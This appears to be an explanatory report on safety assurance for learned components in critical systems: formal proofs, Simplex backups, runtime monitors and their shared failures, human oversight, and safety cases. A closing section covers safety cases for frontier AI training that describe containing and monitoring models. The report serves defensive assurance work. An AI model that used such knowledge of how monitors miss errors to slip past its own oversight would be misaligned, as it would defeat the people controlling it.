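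The weakness is that the generator is learned too. If its training pictures contained no snow, or if it renders every sign clean, the proof doesn't cover snow or dirty signs. A counterexample might also be a picture that no real camera would produce. Engineers would have to show that the generator can reproduce every relevant view closely enough, which brings back the problem of checking a simulator. Still, a proof for every position on a modelled taxiway addresses the real hazard much more closely than a proof about faint changes to one photograph.

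### Proofs about the whole control loop

Each property in the ACAS Xu table concerns a single piece of advice. Proving these properties doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had identified safe regions for a table-based version of the system.

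A closed-loop proof includes the network and the thing it controls. Suppose a network controls the water level in a tank, and s is the distance in metres from the correct level. Every minute the network makes a correction u, and outside disturbances change the level by some amount d of up to 0.2 metres:

next s = s + u + d.

A verifier proves that whenever s is between −1 and 1, u is within 0.1 of −0.5s. (The taxiing proofs have this form. They show that the steering command stays in a narrow band around a simple formula.) The size of the next s is then at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8 metres. A level that starts within 1 metre of the correct one will therefore be within 1 metre a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. A single proof about the network thus covers unlimited running time, which no amount of testing could do. But if real disturbances can reach 0.5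 metres, the limit becomes 1.1 metres and the argument no longer works.

The competition includes 12 cases of this kind, with systems described by two to six numbers. The verifier must show that every state marked as safe meets the safety limits, and that the controller never moves the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of its 80 cases. In this set, a small neural network also represents the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

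None of the networks in the competition controls a nuclear plant. The closest one predicts how to run an electricity grid's generators and power lines. The property to be proved is that its plan breaks physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a line, by no more than a set tolerance. The range of electricity demand in these cases doesn't exactly follow physical laws, so the cases are better evidence about the verifiers than about the safety of a grid.

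Control networks suit formal verification much better than image recognition does. They usually have fewer inputs, and engineers can state limits on speed, pressure or temperature in numbers. Sometimes they can also state how the output should respond to wear. For a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, Collins Aerospace supplied the requirement that certain changes in the readings must always move the estimate in the same direction. Seven tools solved all 62 of the cases based on this network. (Engineers can apply the same methods to a simple backup controller.)

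A closed-loop proof could also support a numerical claim. If engineers prove the network safe for every input in S, its probability of failure on demand is no higher than the chance that a demand falls outside S, provided the proof, the property and the plant model are right. To claim a probability no higher than 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 independent, representative demands that all fall inside S. They would only have to record the inputs, not judge the network's answers, so suitable records from an existing plant might be enough. If they later retrained the network, they could prove the property again and reuse the same records, as long as the new network didn't change which demands arise.

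## Monitors, backups and redundancy around a learned component

To prove a network safe, engineers must be able to state the required property, and a verifier must be able to handle the network. Many learned components meet neither condition, so engineers often base the safety claim on a simpler part of the system. In this approach, called runtime assurance, the learned component runs in normal operation and a separate mechanism takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. If conventional methods can assure that mechanism, the safety case needs to claim little about the network.

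The same design can protect against human failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. An automatic system calculated that a crash was close, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

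### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but lacks any guarantee, a simple backup controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system to balance a pendulum upright on the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. Their complex controller is a neural network with 769 adjustable parameters. The backup is a standard formula that multiplies each error in position and speed by a fixed number and adds the results.

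Two angles and two speeds describe the pendulum's state, x. The researchers calculated a region of states from which the backup should always be able to bring the pendulum upright again:

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a grid of fixed numbers. This reduces the whole state to a single index, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor calculates the index every 2 milliseconds. If it reaches 1, or if the network's commands stop arriving on time, the backup takes over. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might alternate rapidly. In one test, a strong push led the network towards instability, and the backup restored the balance before the network resumed.

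The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover, not whether the network's commands are good, so the same monitor works with any network.

One bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the next check, which weakens the guarantee. A stricter monitor would predict the next state and switch to the backup if that state fell outside the region. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because computing time was short, the calculated region was smaller than the true one, and the problem never arose in their tests. They also sampled states along the edge of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered the pendulum from every state sampled. They acknowledge that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

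In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain the benefit of a monitor in the terms of IEC 61508. If the monitor meets the safety integrity level that the hazard requires, developers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety. But they must first show that the two are sufficiently independent, by analysing shared causes of failure and failures that could spread from one to the other.

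### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor must switch to the backup while the backup still has time to reach a safe state, which means before a safety limit is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a car with speed v, brakes that slow it by b metres per second every second, and a delay t before they act, the distance it needs is

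v · t + v² ÷ (2b).

At 20 metres per second, with a braking deceleration b of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. A monitor that switches 45 metres from an obstacle is too late. On a wet road, where b might be only 3, the car needs about 77 metres, so a monitor designed for a dry road would also switch too late.

The backup must also reach a state that it can maintain. Cars can stop, aeroplanes can fly in circles and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A reactor can shut down, but its fuel still needs cooling. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, therefore counts emergency diesel generators as well as the reactor protection system among the "Guardian Angels" that could operate alongside an AI system in a nuclear plant.

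Calculating the recoverable region in advance is too hard for complicated systems. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state, and switch to the backup when the simulated manoeuvre comes close to breaking a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better when the surroundings change, but the forecast becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre takes.

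### What a monitor is worth

The pendulum's monitor compares a measured state with a calculated region. Many other monitors have to catch individual mistakes, and they will miss some. For such a system,

probability of system failure = probability that the component errs × probability that the monitor misses that error.

If the component errs on 1 demand in 100 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors, the system fails on 1 demand in 10,000. Two mediocre parts therefore appear to reach 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, the best claim ONR allows for a single computer.

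However, the monitor's miss rate must be its rate on the component's actual errors, which may be the hardest cases for the monitor too. Suppose a share c of the errors arise in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as fog in front of two cameras. Let p be the component's error rate and m the monitor's miss rate in other conditions. Then

probability of system failure = p · (c + (1 − c) · m).

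If p and m are both 10⁻² and c is 0.1, the result is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. This is about eleven times the 10⁻⁴ obtained by simply multiplying p and m.

| Share of errors that also blind the monitor | System failure if the monitor otherwise misses 1 in 100 | System failure if it otherwise misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
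| 1 in 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 2 | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |

If a tenth of a learned component's errors occur in conditions in which its monitor also fails, then making the monitor a hundred times better in all other conditions hardly helps. Such common-cause failure also limited the reliability anyone could claim for Sizewell B's protection systems.

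To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 of a component's errors, testers need about 300 independent errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the component errs once in 100 demands, collecting 300 errors takes about 30,000 demands. Testing the whole system on that many demands without a failure would directly support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Making separate claims for the component and the monitor therefore saves testing only if testers can produce realistic errors faster than they occur in use, or if analysis of the monitor can replace some of the tests.

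Retraining the component can also undermine the evidence. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, but the monitor would have caught all the errors that disappeared. The system then fails exactly as often as before, and the monitor's miss rate has doubled even though the monitor is unchanged.

Much of the appeal of using a gate to check a learned component's proposed actions is that developers can retrain the component freely. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, describes the promise as a safety case that attaches to the gate, so that developers can replace the component without repeating the argument. The paper argues that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for this. A worst-case guarantee covering every command the component could give would still hold after retraining, but a miss rate measured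 on one version's errors may not.

### Do separately made parts fail together?

The usual defence against common-cause failure is to build the parts differently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this idea for software. Working from the same specification, students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases.

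The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same inputs.

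The experiment is evidence against assuming independence, but not against diversity. Its published counts imply that two programs chosen at random would fail together on about 13 cases in a million. One program alone would fail on about 700. A second program therefore made a joint failure some 50 times rarer than a single one, whereas independence would have promised an improvement of well over 1,000 times. (Student programs for a small problem may not be a good guide to the size of the benefit in a nuclear plant.)

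Neural networks share errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images different networks got wrong, and found that convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, were remarkably consistent with one another whatever their design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more than random guessing would produce. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different suppliers. Language models are very different from reactor protection systems, but these results make it hard to assume that a second network from another company will catch the first one's mistakes.

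Small changes in training do little to remove the main causes of shared failures. Adelard notes that developers could train copies on different subsets of the data or present the data in a different order, but that the effect is unpredictable and each version needs its own tests. Incomplete requirements or wrong training data would still affect every copy. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more learned components with different models, data and development teams. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a further step, which is to use different kinds of algorithm or sensor.

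Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse designs are generally more reliable but, like Butler and Finelli, reject claims that assume independence. They call it naive to multiply 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴ and claim 10⁻⁸. They see more value in diversity as one step in a series of defences. In a nuclear plant, a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system can be useful even if it isn't independent of the control system, because the shutdown system faces fewer demands if the limitation system prevents most excursions.

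### When the monitor also has to recognise things

Bloomfield and Rushby separate systems whose guards work without AI from systems whose guards depend on it. They place an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace in the first group, because ordinary navigation equipment can check its position and ordinary guidance can turn it back. Most driverless cars belong in the second group. Their monitors need more than the few measurements that are enough for a pendulum, because they must locate pedestrians, and usually only a learned component can do that.

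If the monitor uses the same network output as the car's planner, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses. For such errors, c is 1 in the formula, so the monitor adds no protection.

A car with several sensors can still fail to avoid a collision, as an Uber test car did when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. With the brakes in the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in four seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it never correctly predicted where she was going.

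A simple emergency brake based on conventional software is easier to assure, but it mainly covers collisions straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining it with a learned driving system and a different learned safety system. The two learned systems would handle nearly everything, and the brake would act only when both had failed. Another option is to change the job so that the monitor doesn't need to recognise much. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need to distinguish cyclists from lorries.

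### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor detects inputs unlike those in the training data, where a network's behaviour is least predictable. It usually calculates a score from the network's outputs or internal values and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

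Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that 5% of familiar images cause a false alarm. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant tested a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with unfamiliar images from another collection. A simple detector missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their improved version missed 4.3%. The task is harder with larger photographs and more classes. In *ReAct* (2021), Sun, Guo and Li reported an average miss rate of 31% across four unfamiliar collections for a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The rate was 47% for close-up images of textures. Later detectors have reduced these figures, but images that closely resemble the training classes remain difficult.

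Even the best of these results would mean frequent false alarms in a vehicle. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this would delay its response, and false alarms also tend to come in runs because successive pictures are so alike.

The detector also flags unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about an ordinary one, so even a perfect detector would let some errors through. Adelard adds that these detectors depend on the training data and so have many of the same assurance problems as the network, and it advises against relying on them heavily. It also warns against treating a network's own confidence score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

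### People as monitors

When no automatic monitor is good enough, developers often assign a person to monitor the system. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks and people made the same errors on images only slightly more often than expected by chance, so a person should catch many errors that a second network would share.

That advantage can disappear once the person sees the network's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

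| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As monitors, even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. (A wrong grade isn't always a missed cancer, so the clinical harm could be smaller than the table suggests.)

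People also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Some took more than 20 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car covers about 120 metres in 6.1 seconds, before any braking starts. The safety driver in the Uber crash received no such request, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone until about a second before impact.

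Adelard also describes the opposite problem, in which operators who receive many false alarms from an AI sensor may come to ignore even the real ones. It adds that companies may adopt AI to increase output or employ less skilled staff, which leaves the people in charge with less time and knowledge to find mistakes. A person in that position may become a "liability sink", responsible for errors that nobody could reasonably expect them to notice.

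For nuclear uses, Adelard considers it most realistic to have a person approve all decisions, or at least the key ones. It also suggests having the AI check the operator, alerting them when the two disagree but leaving them the final decision. Having the operator decide before seeing the AI's answer probably preserves more of the independence that makes a human check valuable. This arrangement can't work for a protection system that must act within seconds.

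### Adelard's three justifications

Adelard's 2026 report for ONR sets out three claims that could justify using a learned component whose own reliability nobody can establish. A real safety case would probably use different claims for different hazards.

**The system can tolerate the failure.** Every possible output is safe, so nobody needs to detect the wrong ones. For example, a network might adjust a plant's settings within a range where engineers have shown that every combination is safe, or steer a robot that can't leave an enclosure. This is the strongest of the three claims because it doesn't depend on a monitor. But a random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe, as Adelard observes, so the operator must also show that the network does something useful.

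**Other parts of the system prevent the hazard.** This claim relies on the monitors, backups and human supervisors described above, and on showing that they don't fail along with the network.

**The AI prevents greater risks than it creates.** Here a failure of the AI could cause harm, but the operator argues that using it makes the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable. The clearest case is a machine that replaces a person in a dangerous place. Suppose inspecting a radioactive tank by hand seriously injures a worker once in 2,000 inspections. A robot whose failures would be just as harmful must fail less often than that, which about 6,000 failure-free runs could show with 95% confidence. This is far easier than meeting a target of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

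A comparison of the risks of robotic and manual inspection must include what happens after a failure. If the robot gets stuck once in ten runs, and fetching it is ten times as dangerous as a manual inspection, the rescues alone cancel the benefit. The residual risk must also be tolerable in itself. It is hard to claim a benefit where conventional equipment already does the job well, as in reactor protection.

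### Where the strategy fails

Some systems have no safe state within reach. An aeroplane can circle while its crew deals with a problem, but not for long if it is short of fuel. Even stopping can be harmful. Bloomfield and Rushby write that San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may avoid a collision, but it delays the crew and so makes the emergency they are driving to worse.

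For other tasks, no simple check can tell a right answer from a wrong one, since engineers use learned components mainly where nobody can specify every right answer. The exception is a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a network proposes 100 designs for a part and a trusted calculation rejects 99 of them, the bad designs waste some computing time but don't reduce safety. Operators can likewise try a proposed sequence of actions on a reliable simulation before carrying it out. There is no such check for a network that reports whether a blurred shape is a person.

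A monitor can also be so strict that the learned component adds almost nothing. If a network would cut a plant's energy use by 5%, but the monitor hands control to the backup 90% of the time, the saving falls to 0.5%, which may not pay for the assurance work. Needless interventions also carry risks, and Adelard warns that extra reactor trips could cancel the benefit of adding AI. Loosening the monitor works only if the backup can recover from the additional states this allows.

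In a Simplex design, the network can operate only where engineers have certified that the backup controller can recover, so a cautious estimate of that region restricts even a very good network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a design for a mobile robot that enlarges this region by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation.

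## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A test, a proof and a monitor each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. Engineers must use the safety case to show that these parts fit together, for example that the proof and the test concern the same version of the network.

### A short case for one component

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that others can inspect, such as a test result or a calculation. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Engineers break the top claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each one. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that also shows the assumptions behind each claim.

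Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car. It must find a sign in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. A short case for this detector might look like this:

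- **Overall claim:** the detector meets its three requirements on British roads, in a stated range of weather and light.
- **Argument:** the overall claim follows if these four smaller claims are all true.
  1. A network with an average precision of at least 0.90 meets the three requirements. *Evidence:* calculations from the development images. **(Weakest link)**
  2. The test images represent what the car's camera will see. *Evidence:* a comparison of the cameras and a count of images in each kind of weather.
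  3. The trained network scores at least 0.90 on images its developers never saw. *Evidence:* independent test results.
  4. It still does so on the car's own computer. *Evidence:* the same tests, run on that computer.

Average precision is a common score for object detectors. It is the share of reported signs that are real, averaged as the detector becomes less strict and finds more of the real signs. Signs that the detector never finds count as zero. A detector that makes no false reports but never finds 8% of the signs therefore scores 0.92. It passes the test in claim 3, even though the requirement allows it to miss only 5% of signs.

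Claim 1 is therefore false as it stands, and more testing against the same score would not help. Paterson and colleagues say developers must justify the score by showing that it satisfies all three requirements. In this case it would be simpler to directly measure the share of signs found at the setting the car will use.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The stop-sign example illustrates AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Developers build the safety case alongside the network, filling in a template argument at each stage.

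| Stage | Evidence it produces | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the component, the system and its surroundings; the component's safety requirements | The three requirements above |
| 2. Requirements for the network | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results of expert review or simulation | A score of 0.90, in all stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to signs |
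| 3. Data | Justified data requirements; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; checks on all three | Images from Germany, without the signs that Britain doesn't use; extra synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Training | A log of design choices and reasons; internal test results | An established network design, starting from weights trained for an autonomous truck |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results; proofs where possible; a justification of the test data | Extra images of extreme conditions; the thickest fog in which the network still scores 0.90 |
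| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; checks on the hardware; integration tests | Repeated tests after compressing the network for the car's computer |

The second and third stages can require a lot of data. The example lists six conditions, each with three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the developers must collect images of every viable one. Showing with 95% confidence that the network misses no more than 5% of signs in one combination takes at least 59 independent images without a miss. Covering all 1,728 combinations would take about 100,000 images. Developers who test fewer combinations must also provide evidence that the network performs as expected in the combinations between those tested.

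The people who collect the verification data must work independently of the developers, and they deliberately include many difficult cases. This makes the test more demanding, but engineers must reweight the results, as in importance sampling, to estimate the failure rate in use.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency braking system to avoid hitting pedestrians, and a wildfire alert system. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples, and that how to define precise measures of safety and how to justify the data are still open questions. Developers can use AMLAS to decide what evidence to collect and where it belongs in the argument, but they must still judge how much is enough.

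### How doubt limits a claim

If a reviewer is 99% confident that a component's probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴, there is still a 1% chance that the true probability is higher. An engineer who needs one figure for a plant-wide calculation therefore can't simply use 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011 what figure the engineer can safely use.

Let x be the claimed limit and y the doubt, so that the reviewer's confidence is 1 − y. In the worst case, the component fails with probability exactly x if the claim is true, and fails every time if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

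(1 − y) · x + y · 1 = x + y − xy.

If the claim x is 10⁻⁴ and the doubt y is 10⁻², the bound is 0.0101, or about 10⁻². Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so strengthening the claim to 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence would hardly change the bound. To support a figure of 10⁻³, the reviewer would have to be 99.91% confident in the claim of 10⁻⁴.

This problem arose at Sizewell B. The computer's original target was 10⁻⁴, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because the hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. According to Bishop and colleagues, people seemed at one stage to reason that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ allowed them to treat 10⁻³ as certain. The bound shows that confidence in 10⁻⁴ can justify this on its own only if it is very strong. After the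 plant received its licence, extensive testing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic to be useful by itself, since few components fail every time. Even a short run of successes greatly improves the bound, because it rules out such components. The table applies their formula to a claim of 10⁻⁴.

| Further demands without failure | 90% confident in 10⁻⁴ | 99% confident | 99.9% confident |
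|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The demands must be new ones that the reviewer did not already count when forming the belief.

This method never gives a bound below x, however long the test. To get a lower one, the reviewer must also assign some probability to the component having no faults at all, as in conservative Bayesian inference, and that is hard to justify for a large neural network. If x is 5 × 10⁻⁴, claimed with 95% confidence, and the component then succeeds 1,000 times, the bound is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ without such a belief. It falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if the reviewer is 50% sure that there are no faults, and to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ if 90% sure.

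Another way to strengthen the claim is to limit how wrong it could be, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "chain of confidence". Suppose the reviewer is 99% confident in 10⁻⁴ and also 99.9% confident in 10⁻². The worst case is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.009 × 10⁻² + 0.001 × 1 = 1.2 × 10⁻³,

about eight times better than before. A simple backup could justify the second belief, even if nobody can say much more about the network.

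The bound also shows how much a doubtful assumption can weaken a safety case. About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure support a limit of 10⁻³ on the probability of failure per demand with 99% confidence, if the simulator is realistic and the results are marked correctly. If a reviewer is only 95% sure of those conditions, overall confidence in the limit is about 94%, and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻². Running more tests on the same simulator would barely lower the bound.

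Safety rules rarely require a stated level of confidence. Members of the study group that followed Sizewell B suggested pairing ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") with "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

### Writing down the doubts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the safety case. In each step of the argument, the smaller claims must logically guarantee the larger one. Reviewers should accept the conclusion only if they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds.

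People who build a safety case look for weaknesses in it by recording defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the case might be wrong. A defeater can apply to any claim, argument or piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, somebody must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on record, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how it was answered.

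For the stop-sign detector, one defeater would be "a network can score 0.90 and still miss 8% of signs". This is correct, so the developers must change the requirement. Another would be "the development images came from a different camera". In their example, Paterson and colleagues answer this by stating that the cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution, but a sceptical reviewer would probably want to compare the network's results on images from both cameras. A third would be "the heavy-rain images are synthetic". The developers might accept this as a risk or exclude heavy rain from the operational domain.

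Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish measurements from the predictions people need. A theory is needed to get from a measurement, such as "The network found 96% of the signs in 10,000 test frames", to a prediction, such as "In use, the network will find at least 95% of signs". Such theories exist for some kinds of test on conventional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation largely lacks them.

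Reviewers ask whether a test result would be just as likely if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a network works in fog. Passing a test in clear weather leaves that estimate at 50%, because the network would pass 99% of the time whether or not it works in fog. If a network that works in fog passes a fog test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 10% of the time, passing that test would raise the estimate to about 90%.

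Defeaters cover only the doubts that somebody thinks of. If a component has no complete specification, a reviewer can nearly always imagine another untested condition. Assurance 2.0 would then leave a long list of accepted risks, and someone would still have to decide whether those risks are tolerable together.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry, that a careful one would have revealed the danger. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork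 exercise.

Critics say that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and reading unclear results as favourable. A long document can then make a weak argument look thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, also name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance.

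They respond by building opposition into the process through defeaters, independent reviewers and "counter-cases", which argue that the system is unsafe. Developers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and prepared by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested renaming them "risk cases".

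These measures probably help, but a team can still treat defeaters as a formality and record only those that are easy to refute. A regulator could ask which defeaters led to a change in the design. If none did, the system may be unusually good, but more likely the team didn't look hard enough for defeaters.

### What a change invalidates

Past evidence describes a particular version of a system in particular conditions. For example, part of the Nimrod aircraft's 30-year record dates from before the fleet could refuel in the air. A learned component can change more often than an aircraft, and different kinds of change affect different evidence.

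| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Safety requirements; evidence about separate backups | Internal tests, verification, proofs, tests on the car's computer, the monitor's miss rate |
| New computer or software library | Requirements; checks on the data | Integration tests, and verification on the new equipment |
| New camera | Hazards and braking calculations | Checks that the data are still relevant, and probably data collection, training and all later stages |
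| New country or kind of weather | Some of the design reasoning | The hazard analysis and all six stages |
| Newly discovered hazard | Results that don't depend on it | The hazard analysis, and every stage whose requirements change |

The bound on doubt shows why engineers can't assume that an update is harmless. Suppose they know that the old version's failure probability was at most 10⁻⁴, and are 95% confident that retraining hasn't made it worse. The worst-case failure probability for the new version is then about 5 × 10⁻². Testing the new version on 100 representative demands without failure would reduce this to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

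Engineers can't keep reusing the same test images. If developers see which images the network got wrong and retrain it with those in mind, a good score no longer shows how the network handles new images. An independent team must either keep the test images secret from the developers or collect new ones.

Evidence can also go out of date when the network stays the same. Paterson and colleagues recommend both monitors that can trigger a backup during operation and offline monitoring to check whether the safety requirements are still right. Staff using a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer in clinical practice found a hazard that the designers had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to go back to the original hazard analysis.

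Bloomfield and Rushby expect frequent updates to require more automation. They describe American research on tools that feed new analysis results directly into a safety case. Such tools could save a lot of work after retraining, though someone must still decide whether the old hazards and requirements apply.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, has no single context. Its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write letters or to advise chemical plant operators.

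In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI developers' safety frameworks with eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems. The first five steps, from describing the surroundings to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, depend on the application. The next two, specification and verification, are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. The eighth is the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby found only weak forms of assurance in the corporate and national frameworks they examined, such as "red teaming" (having testers try to provoke bad behaviour), and no mention of protective architectures. They recommend working through representative applications in detail and surrounding the model with guards.

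The proposal to use safety cases for the most advanced models goes back at least to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

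The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. A colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI begins a prepared plan to pause the affected training. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

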